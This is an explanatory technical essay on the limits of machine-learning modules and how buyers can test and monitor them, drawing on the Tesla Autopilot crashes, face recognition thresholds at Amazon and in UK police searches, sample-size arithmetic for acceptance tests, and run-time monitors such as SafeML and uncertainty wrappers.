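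Tesla had passed a form of this limit on to drivers. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so a truck should never turn across the traffic. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, but it was still a highway, so a driver who read only that sentence of the manual could have thought it suitable. The next page more clearly restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps.

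The car itself gave no such indication. It used map data to classify roads, but it classified this one as "preferred" and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 miles per hour. It checked for attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, it detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds and showed seven visual warnings, and each time it let him continue. Mobileye said in a securities filing that it had raised concerns about hands-free use from May 2015, and that Tesla's chief executive had assured it that drivers would have to keep hold of the wheel (Fortune, *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving*, 2016).

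The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In September 2016 Tesla shortened the time before the first warning in many situations and made automatic steering unavailable for up to an hour after three warnings. At the time of the NTSB's report, drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot on struck a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

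### Four thresholds for one service

Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match when the score is above a threshold that the user sets. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members with photographs of other people, the group reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. People of colour made up 20 percent of Congress but 39 percent of the false matches.

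The ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent. An Amazon spokeswoman said that this was acceptable for pictures of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", and that the company guided police customers to 95 percent or higher, according to WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects*. Amazon then raised its recommendation to 99 percent, according to *About Face*, a chronology by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. Amazon said that its documentation already recommended 99 percent. But the ACLU of Northern California pointed out that in June 2017 the company and a sheriff's office in Oregon had published instructions for searching arrest photographs with a threshold of 85 percent.

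Amazon was right that 80 percent is a poor setting for police work. It repeated the test at 99 percent with 850,000 faces instead of 25,000, which gave more chances of a false match. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* describes the results as totally different. But a police force in 2018 could have found four different numbers for this setting from Amazon, and the software used the lowest by default. The word "confidence" can also mislead. A reader may take 80 percent to mean that four matches in five are right, but if the person in the picture isn't in the database, every match is wrong.

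### Face searches in the UK's Police National Database

Raising a threshold also has a drawback, and a British case shows how large it can be. UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs, using a product from the company Cognitec. The government added face searches to the database in 2013 and upgraded them in 2021. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month. They must check every possible match by eye and look for other evidence before acting, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

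In late 2023, the Home Office commissioned an independent test of facial recognition software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The testers reused the Metropolitan Police's pictures of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of another company's product, and searched for these people among about 180,000 photographs. With no minimum similarity score set, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers also searched for volunteers whose photographs were not in the database, and counted how often the software returned somebody else.

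| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost a hundred times as common for Black women as for White women. The test included only 60 Black and 82 White women, so that ratio is very uncertain, but the difference is almost certainly large. The Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In this test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the groups differ most.

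Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches with a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found out only in late November 2025 and said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told earlier.

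A reader of the laboratory's table would not have expected such a fall. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by about 7 percentage points, but three quarters of the police searches that used to return somebody now returned nobody. Some of the lost matches were surely false. Picture quality is another likely reason for the larger fall. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police searches often start from images taken by security cameras or doorbells, or found on social media. The laboratory warns that similarity scores change with picture quality, so users may have to adjust the threshold.

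The laboratory's notation is a good model for a data sheet. The laboratory writes the false match rate at a threshold of 0.80 as FPIR(180000, 0.8) = 2.7%, so the database size and threshold always appear with the figure. A reader can see that the figure doesn't apply directly to a database of 19 million photographs, which offers many more chances of a false match. The notation doesn't include picture quality, and the test did not measure its effect on police pictures.

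Police inspectors who reviewed these searches in 2026 found that blurred pictures and pictures with several faces made results less reliable, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. They also found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match, as Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports. That weakens the safeguard the Home Office relies on. Cognitec says that newer versions of its product have much less bias, and the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government plans to offer forces a different supplier's software in 2027 and to require independent test evidence that such software does not discriminate.

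### What a better data sheet could have changed

Sorting the individual limits works better than sorting whole cases, because the sepsis model alone had limits of two kinds.

| Limit | Who could have known it in advance | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's first AUC did not measure warning ahead of the clinician | Epic | Could have been stated beside the figure |
| Autopilot was not for roads with crossing traffic | Mobileye and Tesla | Stated, but ignored |
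| Amazon's default threshold was wrong for police work | Amazon | Stated in one place, contradicted in others |
| The right sepsis threshold differs widely between hospitals | Nobody, for a given hospital | Unknown before local testing |
| Face searches return many more false matches for Black women | Anyone who tested for it | Unknown at first, then known and accepted |

A better data sheet would have helped most with Epic's first version. If it had said beside the AUC that onset meant the moment of treatment, hospitals could have seen that the AUC did not show whether the model could alert a doctor in time. Amazon could have done even better than a data sheet by asking police customers to choose a threshold, instead of supplying a default meant for holiday pictures and furniture.

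More documentation probably wouldn't have helped much at Williston. The manual already stated the limit, among 16 warnings in ten pages, and the car had the map data to apply it. When software can check a limit, preventing the module from running outside it is safer than relying on the user to remember it.

The British forces also had the information, from at least September 2024. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women. The police lacked a setting that gave them both enough leads and equal treatment, and a data sheet can't create one. But they could have learned from a data sheet, before they bought the software, that they would have to choose between the two.

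Even a completely candid supplier could not have listed the right sepsis alert threshold for a new hospital. If Epic had published the results from all four health systems, a fifth hospital would still have had to run the model on its own patients to find out whether to set its alerts at 14 or 37.

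## Testing the module under the buyer's own conditions

A buyer can test a module without having its training data or knowing how it works inside. The buyer gives it cases from the use domain, compares its output with the right answers, and calculates how high its error rate could be. The buyer also needs a target error rate to judge the result, because whether a miss rate of 1 in 500 is acceptable depends on what the rest of the system can tolerate.

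### From a hazard to a tolerable miss rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a performance target for an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs during taxiing and alerts the crew. Pilots are supposed to see these signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment divided this allowance among the parts of the system. It assigned 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, then halved that figure because an average flight passes two signs. The module may therefore fail to confirm a sign at most once in 5,000 approaches.

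On each approach the module examines 12 pictures, and it confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them. It fails only when it misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses the sign in any one picture with probability p, independently of the other pictures, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed over k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 12. At p = 0.124, P uses up the whole allowance of 1 in 5,000. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which brings P down to about 1 in 20,000. A module that misses the sign in every tenth picture would be good enough.

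That result depends heavily on the pictures being independent, and they aren't. If glare hides the sign in the first picture, it probably hides it in the next one too. In the worst case, a module recognizes nine signs in ten in every picture and never recognizes the tenth. It meets the requirement of 0.1 per picture but fails on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the limit of 1 in 5,000. Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. The buyer therefore has to test whole approaches against the limit. The figure per picture is still useful for rejecting hopeless modules early.

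For the warehouse truck, the natural unit is the encounter, and a miss is an encounter in which the camera fails to report the person in time for the truck to stop. Suppose the company will accept one collision with a person in 100 years of operation. Suppose a separate laser scanner stops the truck in all but 1 in 10,000 of the encounters that the camera misses. The truck has about 7.3 million encounters in 100 years, so the camera may miss 10,000 of them, or 1 in 730. The buyer rounds this down to 1 in 1,000.

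The scanner's figure must hold for the people the camera misses, not for people in general. Someone lying on the floor, for example, may be both too small for the camera and below the scanner's beam. If the scanner fails for 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses, the tolerable miss rate falls to 1 in 73,000.

### How many trials it takes

If a module's true miss rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The buyer wants a module at the limit to have at most a 5 percent chance of doing so, which requires

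n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 2,995 trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 299 for a limit of 1 in 100. After n trials without a miss, the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

Any miss raises the number:

| Misses in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Days at 200 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 15 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 24 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 32 |
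| 5 | about 10,510 | 53 |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 85 |

The buyer should choose a row before the test starts. A buyer who plans for no misses and moves down a row after each miss gives a bad module several chances to pass, which raises the risk of accepting it above 5 percent.

The shortest test also often rejects good modules. A camera that misses 1 person in 2,000 has half the allowed miss rate, but only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that limits the risk of both rejecting a good module and accepting a bad one. The buyer needs about 31,500 encounters, or more than five months of recordings, to pass this camera 95 percent of the time and a camera at the limit only 5 percent of the time.

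Measuring a rate precisely takes more data than showing that it is low. Pai calculates that it takes 26,393 independent pictures to measure the sign detector's miss rate per picture to within 1.2 percentage points, with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The formula is conservative because it assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed.

### Why 3,000 pictures are not 3,000 trials

When a person comes into view 12 metres ahead of the truck, the truck takes 4.5 seconds to come within 3 metres of them. In that time, a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 45 pictures of the same person in the same clothes and light. A buyer with 3,000 pictures and no misses may therefore have recorded only 67 encounters, which support an upper bound on the miss rate of about 4.4 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

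Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much a test's result can depend on what counts as one trial. They tested laser-based car detectors on KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of driving recordings. The detectors discard reports whose uncertainty is above a threshold, and Patel and Jung checked whether a threshold that keeps false reports below a limit in one condition also does so in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as a trial, 168 of their 240 comparisons were conclusive. When they counted each continuous recording as one trial, only 5 were, all at a loose limit of 10 percent that they had included for exploration. The nuScenes test data contain 6,019 frames but come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each, and confirming a limit of 1 percent requires at least 299 recordings.

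*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) also calculates its main results per recording, for the same reason. It has only 86 unsafe events for each configuration, so a single event changes the result by more than a percentage point.

Encounters can depend on each other too. If the warehouse employs 25 people, 3,000 encounters show the same 25, and a camera that detects one person's dark coat poorly will miss that person repeatedly. The buyer can check by counting how many people, days and aisles the misses come from. If most misses come from one person, the formulas above are too optimistic, and the buyer should record more people instead of more hours.

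### Combinations of conditions

So far the test has a single target for all encounters, but a buyer may want assurance for every combination of conditions. Suppose the buyer replaces camera height, which never changes, with skin tone, and divides each of the eight parameters into four levels, giving 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Testing each to 1 in 1,000 would take 65,536 × 2,995, or about 196 million trials, and the warehouse would need almost 2,700 years to supply that many encounters.

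Software testers have long dealt with this problem by covering every pair of values. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are only 448 pairs of values to cover. Each scene contains 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair, such as dim light with a crouching person or a wet floor with dark clothes.

If the camera always fails when two particular conditions meet, this test will find the failure. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures come from interactions between a few factors. The test can miss a failure that needs dim light, dark clothes and a wet floor together, because 30 scenes contain at most 1,680 of the 3,584 possible triples. *M3-Test* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers only interactions between the factors that the tester has defined. If "dirty lens" combines dust and grease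 in one level, the scenes don't have to include both.

Testing one scene per pair also reveals little about miss rates. A camera that misses 10 percent of people in some pair of conditions will pass that scene nine times out of ten. To give every pair its 2,995 trials, the buyer needs at least 47,920 trials in a balanced design, which is feasible for a staged test but expensive. If each of the 448 bounds is set at 95 percent confidence, some would probably be wrong by chance. Keeping the chance of any wrong bound at 5 percent takes roughly three times as many trials.

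The buyer also cannot use the average result of such a test as the miss rate in the warehouse, because a balanced design puts a quarter of its scenes in each level of light, while only 3 percent of encounters take place in the darkest part of the building. Wiesbrock and colleagues found in earlier experiments that even a rough model of how often conditions occur gave better estimates than selecting scenes by combinations of conditions.

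### Removing combinations that cannot matter

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, reduce the number of combinations by working out which ones are irrelevant. Their method has five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and the intensity of rain.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the connection is a physical law or only a tendency in the data.
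3. Use these connections to exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each remaining range into bands, with narrower bands where small differences affect safety more.
5. Check which combinations the existing tests include, and turn the missing ones into new tests.

Stefani and colleagues tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest and the previous advice. Dividing these inputs into bands gives 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by assuming the other aircraft always flies level and ignoring the previous advice.

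The team then excluded combinations in which one aircraft could not come within 100 feet of the other's altitude in the time left. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can cover about 53 feet per second. With ten seconds left, it can get that close only if the two are now at most about 633 feet apart vertically. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range of 1,500 feet remains. The team also excluded encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

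The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36 percent) but only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62 percent). More than two thirds of the covered combinations were ones the team later excluded. The useful result is the list of combinations the simulations didn't cover. The low percentage isn't evidence against the system, because nobody had designed these simulations for coverage.

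The reduction may have removed safety-relevant combinations, although the paper describes it as keeping them all. The largest cut, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, came from fixing two inputs to keep the demonstration simple, even though real aircraft climb and descend. Aircraft that are moving apart are not necessarily safe either, because a faulty network could tell a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft.

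A combination counts as covered once one test falls within it, even if the system failed that test. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage shows where somebody has tested, not that the model behaves correctly there.

Physical laws rule out fewer combinations in the warehouse. If two of the four light levels are bright and one of the four floor levels is wet, excluding wet floors in bright light removes 8,192 of the 65,536 combinations. But that exclusion depends on the cleaners' habit of mopping at night, and a bucket spilled at noon would make it wrong.

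### One estimate for each situation

A buyer who can't test every combination thoroughly can at least see which situations the tests support. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. The basic calculation is short:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

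uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 50 percent and the uncertainty is 1. Each new result moves the estimate towards the observed rate and reduces the uncertainty. If the situation is uncertain, the method splits the result between the possible situations. For example, if the module fails when there is an 80 percent chance that it is raining, the method adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.

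In a simulated trial of 5,000 operating cycles, the method recovered the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set for eight situations. They then tested the YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving pictures labelled by weather and time of day. They trained it on 70,000 of the pictures and counted the people it found and missed in another 10,000.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
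|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure is a good guide to how the module performs on clear days but a poor one for fog. Only 22 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk, and some may be in the same picture, so the true rate there could be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent. Even 45 percent is well below the average. A buyer who operates in fog can see from this table that they should either test the module in fog or avoid using it there.

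The method can also combine the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For BDD100K the weights came from the same pictures, so the estimate was again 65.3 percent, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the simple average. The combined estimate accounts for the fact that some situations have few data and that the weights are themselves estimates. A buyer would instead take the weights from the use domain.

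Estimates for rare situations are sensitive to wrong labels. Herd and colleagues relabelled some clear-day results as other situations to imitate a faulty weather label, and even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. By their formula, mislabelling just 1 percent of the clear-day results as fog would raise it from 25 to about 51 percent. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03, so the wrong estimate would look more reliable. Their conclusion that such errors mostly blur the differences between situations and don't create false confidence therefore seems too generous where data are scarce.

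The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and it counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one straight ahead. Eight parameters at four levels each would again produce 65,536 situations, most of them empty, so a buyer would do better to start with the two or three parameters that seem to affect the miss rate most.

### Putting the test set together

The buyer can record common situations during ordinary operation. In the warehouse, this means mounting the camera on a truck that a person drives and recording for several weeks while the module runs without controlling anything. The buyer has to stage rarer situations with volunteers or dummies, because collecting 2,995 encounters would take 16 months in the darkest band of light and about 410 years with someone lying on the floor.

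Staging changes the proportions of different kinds of encounters, so the buyer weights each result by the share of real encounters it represents. In Wiesbrock's example, both testers would have reached the right answer, 90.7 percent, if they had weighted their results by the actual numbers of cats and dogs. Weighting also shows where a small test is enough. If 299 staged encounters in the darkest band produce no misses, the miss rate there is below 1 percent. Because the band accounts for 3 percent of encounters, it adds at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall miss rate, although it must still meet its own limit.

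Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to check whether test data match the expected mix. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers take the expected mix from real recordings if possible, and otherwise from simulations, physical assumptions or experts, in that order. They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one below 0.15 as good.

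These thresholds are rules of thumb, and a test set can meet them while leaving out a rare condition. In the warehouse, the lens is very dirty in 1 percent of encounters. A test set with no such pictures, but otherwise in proportion, would have a divergence of about 0.08 and count as good. The check for combinations, which comes next in the procedure, should catch the gap. A consortium that tried many such tools for EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) found none that directly measured whether data are complete or representative, and all of them still needed careful analysis by experts.

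With simulated pictures, software could work through the 196 million warehouse trials in about 23 days at 100 scenes a second. A simulated encounter can be almost the same as a real one for a collision avoidance network that takes only a few numbers as input. But a camera module may recognize a drawn person in a drawn aisle more or less reliably than a real person. Before relying on simulated results, the buyer should recreate a few hundred real encounters in the simulator and check whether the module misses the same people. If it doesn't, the buyer can still use the simulator to choose combinations to stage in the building, but shouldn't treat its miss rates as evidence.

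Wiesbrock recommends that testers work independently of the developers, because methods that start from the training data can't reveal that those data are one-sided. A buyer of an off-the-shelf module has this independence almost automatically but can easily lose it, for instance by asking the supplier which scenes to record. The people who choose the module also shouldn't decide afterwards which misses count. Patel and Jung wrote down and dated their limits, conditions and predictions before they calculated any outcome, which a buyer can also do in an afternoon.

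The test must use the same threshold as the truck, and the buyer should report false alarms as well as misses. In Patel and Jung's frame-by-frame results, the share of false reports at a threshold chosen in clear weather rose from 9 to 17 percent in rain. The AUC did not show this decline, since it improved slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. Thresholds that kept false reports below 1 percent in a new condition discarded at least 71 percent of the correct reports.

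### How a test can mislead

Developers have used the best-known public test data for years to train and tune their models. A module may do well on these data because it was trained or tuned on the same pictures or very similar ones. A large drop in performance on new pictures of the same kind, taken by the buyer, is a sign of this. Patel and Jung say that KITTI and nuScenes can't replace data from the product's own operating conditions.

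The buyer's own test set also becomes less reliable as more modules are tested on it. Suppose a buyer runs the test of 2,995 trials on ten modules, each with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, so if their results are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes. The winner will then probably score worse on new encounters. A buyer who compares several modules should hold back some recordings and use them only once, to test the winner.

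Convenient sampling is harder to notice, because nothing in the results looks wrong. For example, the test team may work only the day shift, record in the aisle next to its office and recruit colleagues who wear clean vests. The buyer can find part of the problem, such as too few dim scenes, by comparing the recordings with the table of conditions. To find the rest, the buyer can compare miss rates between days, aisles and groups of people. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain under the same listed conditions, something unlisted affects the module, and the team has probably sampled too little of it.

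The labels can be wrong in the same places as the module. To save time, many teams let software mark the people in each picture and ask staff to correct the marks. Staff easily overlook a person the software has missed. Suppose 10,000 people appear in the recordings, the module misses 200 of them, and the labels leave out 500. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the labels leave out about 10 of the 200, and the measured miss rate is 190 out of 9,500, or the correct 2 percent. If the labels leave out 100 of the 200, the measured rate is 100 out of 9,500, or about 1.1 percent.

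*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a way to measure such shared blindness when one AI system checks software that another wrote. It compares how often the checker misses the builder's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. The warehouse buyer can adapt this by having two people label a few hundred encounters from raw video that shows no software marks. If the usual labels omit a larger share of the people the module missed than of the people it detected, the measured miss rate is too low.

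## Checking during operation that conditions still hold

A test before use covers only the conditions present while the buyer was recording. The warehouse may later replace its lamps or start storing goods in reflective wrapping. The truck changes too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists faults that alter a model's input while the surroundings stay the same. A camera may start to blur, a worn mounting may vibrate, or one program may assume Celsius while another uses Fahrenheit.

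A run-time monitor separately checks, during operation, whether the system can rely on the module's output. It lets the truck slow down or stop when the output is doubtful, though it doesn't make the module more accurate. The buyer then has to show only that the monitor detects the conditions in which the module may not work, rather than that the module works in every condition.

### Measuring the listed conditions

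The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit. If the buyer tested the camera down to 10 lux, the truck can stop relying on it below 12 lux, which leaves a margin for the light sensor's error. Wheel sensors measure the truck's speed, and the navigation system reports which aisle it is in. These checks work with a sealed module because none of the readings come from it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that engineers can verify and certify monitors based on such rules.

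Hospitals can use the same method. Software could withhold a patient's first-hour sepsis scores until a blood count arrives, or set aside any discharge letter that isn't on the standard form for a person to handle.

Fixed light sensors along the aisles would be better than one on the truck, because the person may be 12 metres away in a darker part of the aisle. To check for lens dirt, the truck can photograph a test card whenever it charges. If the buyer can't get pictures out of the module, they can put a dummy there instead and take the truck out of service when the module fails to report the dummy. That would reveal a very dirty lens, but probably not one with just enough dirt to make the module miss only distant people in dark clothes.

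In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta (2025) describe a tool that DLR is developing to check operating conditions systematically for aircraft. Engineers write the operational design domain once in a machine-readable form, and software uses it to generate test scenarios and to monitor conditions in flight. They report no results yet.

These monitors can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, such as the flickering lamps.

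### Comparing inputs with reference data

Out-of-distribution detectors check for inputs unlike those in a reference collection, so they may detect a change that isn't on the list. Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, helped to develop one such method, SafeML, and describes it in *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024). Before use, engineers choose features of the input, such as a picture's brightness. For each feature, they store a curve, F(x), which gives the share of reference inputs with a value of x or less. During operation, software collects recent inputs in a buffer, computes the same kind of curve, G(x), and raises an alarm if the distance between the two curves exceeds a threshold.

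SafeML can use several distance measures from statistics:

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | The largest gap between F and G at any value |
| Wasserstein | The area between the two curves |
| Cramér-von Mises | The squared gaps, added up over the data |
| Anderson-Darling | The same, with more weight on very low and very high values |

Suppose that 10 percent of the reference pictures have a brightness of 40 or less, on a scale from 0 to 255, and that 55 percent of the latest pictures do. These shares differ by 0.45, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at least 0.45. If every picture has become 20 units darker, the Wasserstein distance is 20.

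Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, worked out how large the buffer and the threshold should be for a small classifier of driving styles in a simulator. They calculated that the buffer needed 91 samples and used 120, or four seconds of driving. Misclassified data were about four times as far from the training data as correctly classified data, so they first set the threshold at the distance of the misclassified data, then raised it in small steps to reduce false alarms. This worked reasonably well for moderate driving and much worse for dangerous driving. These results cover only clear cases, because a batch counted as good if at least 96 of its 120 answers were right and as bad only if all 120 were wrong.

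The truck travels 8 metres in four seconds and needs only 3 metres to stop, so this monitor can't protect somebody who has just stepped into the aisle. It is better suited to slow changes, such as ageing lamps or new packaging. For those, the buffer should cover a whole shift, because four seconds of pictures mostly show one aisle, which looks different from the building as a whole even on a normal day.

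A distance by itself is hard to interpret. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), researchers corrupted pictures to varying degrees and fitted a curve that converts the distance into an estimate of the model's uncertainty. They tried it on a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The estimates were 1 to 15 percent for batches of COCO pictures and 43 to 47 percent for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, so the monitor clearly detected the change. But the researchers don't report how many people the detector missed in Cityscapes, so we can't tell whether the estimates were right.

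SafeML normally needs the training data, which most suppliers don't share. A buyer with a sealed module can instead use recordings from their own test as the reference. The monitor then detects departures from the conditions the buyer tested, and the buyer's miss rate depends on those conditions anyway. If the module doesn't release its pictures, a cheap second camera can supply them. A supplier could help by publishing the reference curves, which would reveal little about individual pictures. Fraunhofer IESE also used values from the network's second-to-last layer, which only the supplier can make available.

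A model can handle an unusual input correctly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticize detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty or its internal features, because neither reliably shows whether an input is unfamiliar. For example, a person half hidden by a rack may make the model uncertain even though such scenes are common in its training data. The model may also confidently mistake a worker in a new lifting frame for equipment. The researchers found that larger models and more data don't solve this problem.

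### An error estimate for each output

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each report, but the score often doesn't match the true chance of an error. Kläs and Sembach at Fraunhofer IESE introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which estimates this chance from outside the model. It separates errors the model makes even with good inputs, errors due to poor input quality, and errors due to use outside the intended scope.

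To build a wrapper, engineers run the module on labelled examples and record whether each answer was right, along with factors such as rain, light and lens dirt. A decision tree uses these factors to group examples on which the module is about equally likely to be wrong. It might split the examples at 50 lux, then split the darker ones by lens dirt. The engineers then count the errors in each group on fresh data that match the intended use, and calculate an upper bound on each group's error rate. During operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching group and returns that group's bound.

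Another part of the wrapper estimates the probability, s, that the system is outside its scope, for example from its GPS position. If q is the group's bound, a cautious engineer can assume that the module is always wrong outside its scope and calculate the total uncertainty as

u = s + (1 − s) × q

With s at 2 percent and q at 1 percent, u is about 3 percent. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a network that reports a speed limit sign. At a confidence level of 99.99 percent, the wrapper's upper bound on the chance of an error is 0.2, 1.7 or 100 percent, depending on the situation.

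*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to series of pictures. The network misread 7.9 percent of traffic sign pictures with added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. A majority vote over successive pictures of the same sign reduced this to 5.6 percent. For 65.9 percent of cases, the wrapper could put the error at no more than 0.72 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. The data behind these bounds came from only 392 original series, each altered in 28 ways, so the true confidence is probably lower. The test also left out the scope part and used only data from within the scope, so it doesn't show whether a wrapper would detect that a car had left the country it was meant for.

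Each group in the tree needs its own evidence. By the formula used earlier for planning tests, showing with 99.9 percent confidence that a group's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 6,905 independent examples from that group, with no errors.

A buyer can build a wrapper around a sealed module to estimate its uncertainty. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) did this in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* for YOLOv3, a detector they obtained ready-trained, using about two million simulated examples of pedestrians. A decision tree's uncertainty estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away, so they tried five smoother methods. All five underestimated the error much more than the plain tree did, so the jumps are probably worth accepting.

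The factors included each pedestrian's distance and how much of the body was hidden, which the simulator supplied even for pedestrians the detector had missed. On a real truck, the wrapper can't get the distance of a person the camera hasn't found unless another sensor finds them. Otherwise, it has to use factors that describe the whole scene, such as light and lens dirt. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a wrapper used on an existing component at the automotive firm IAV, but gives no figures.

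### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 percent of the truck's encounters are out of domain, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of these and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 encounters, or 50 days of operation, the buyer can expect:

| | Out of domain | In domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

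Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 percent, are real. The truck has about 12 alarms a day, and ten of them are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the buyer would need a monitor with a false alarm rate just under 1 percent.

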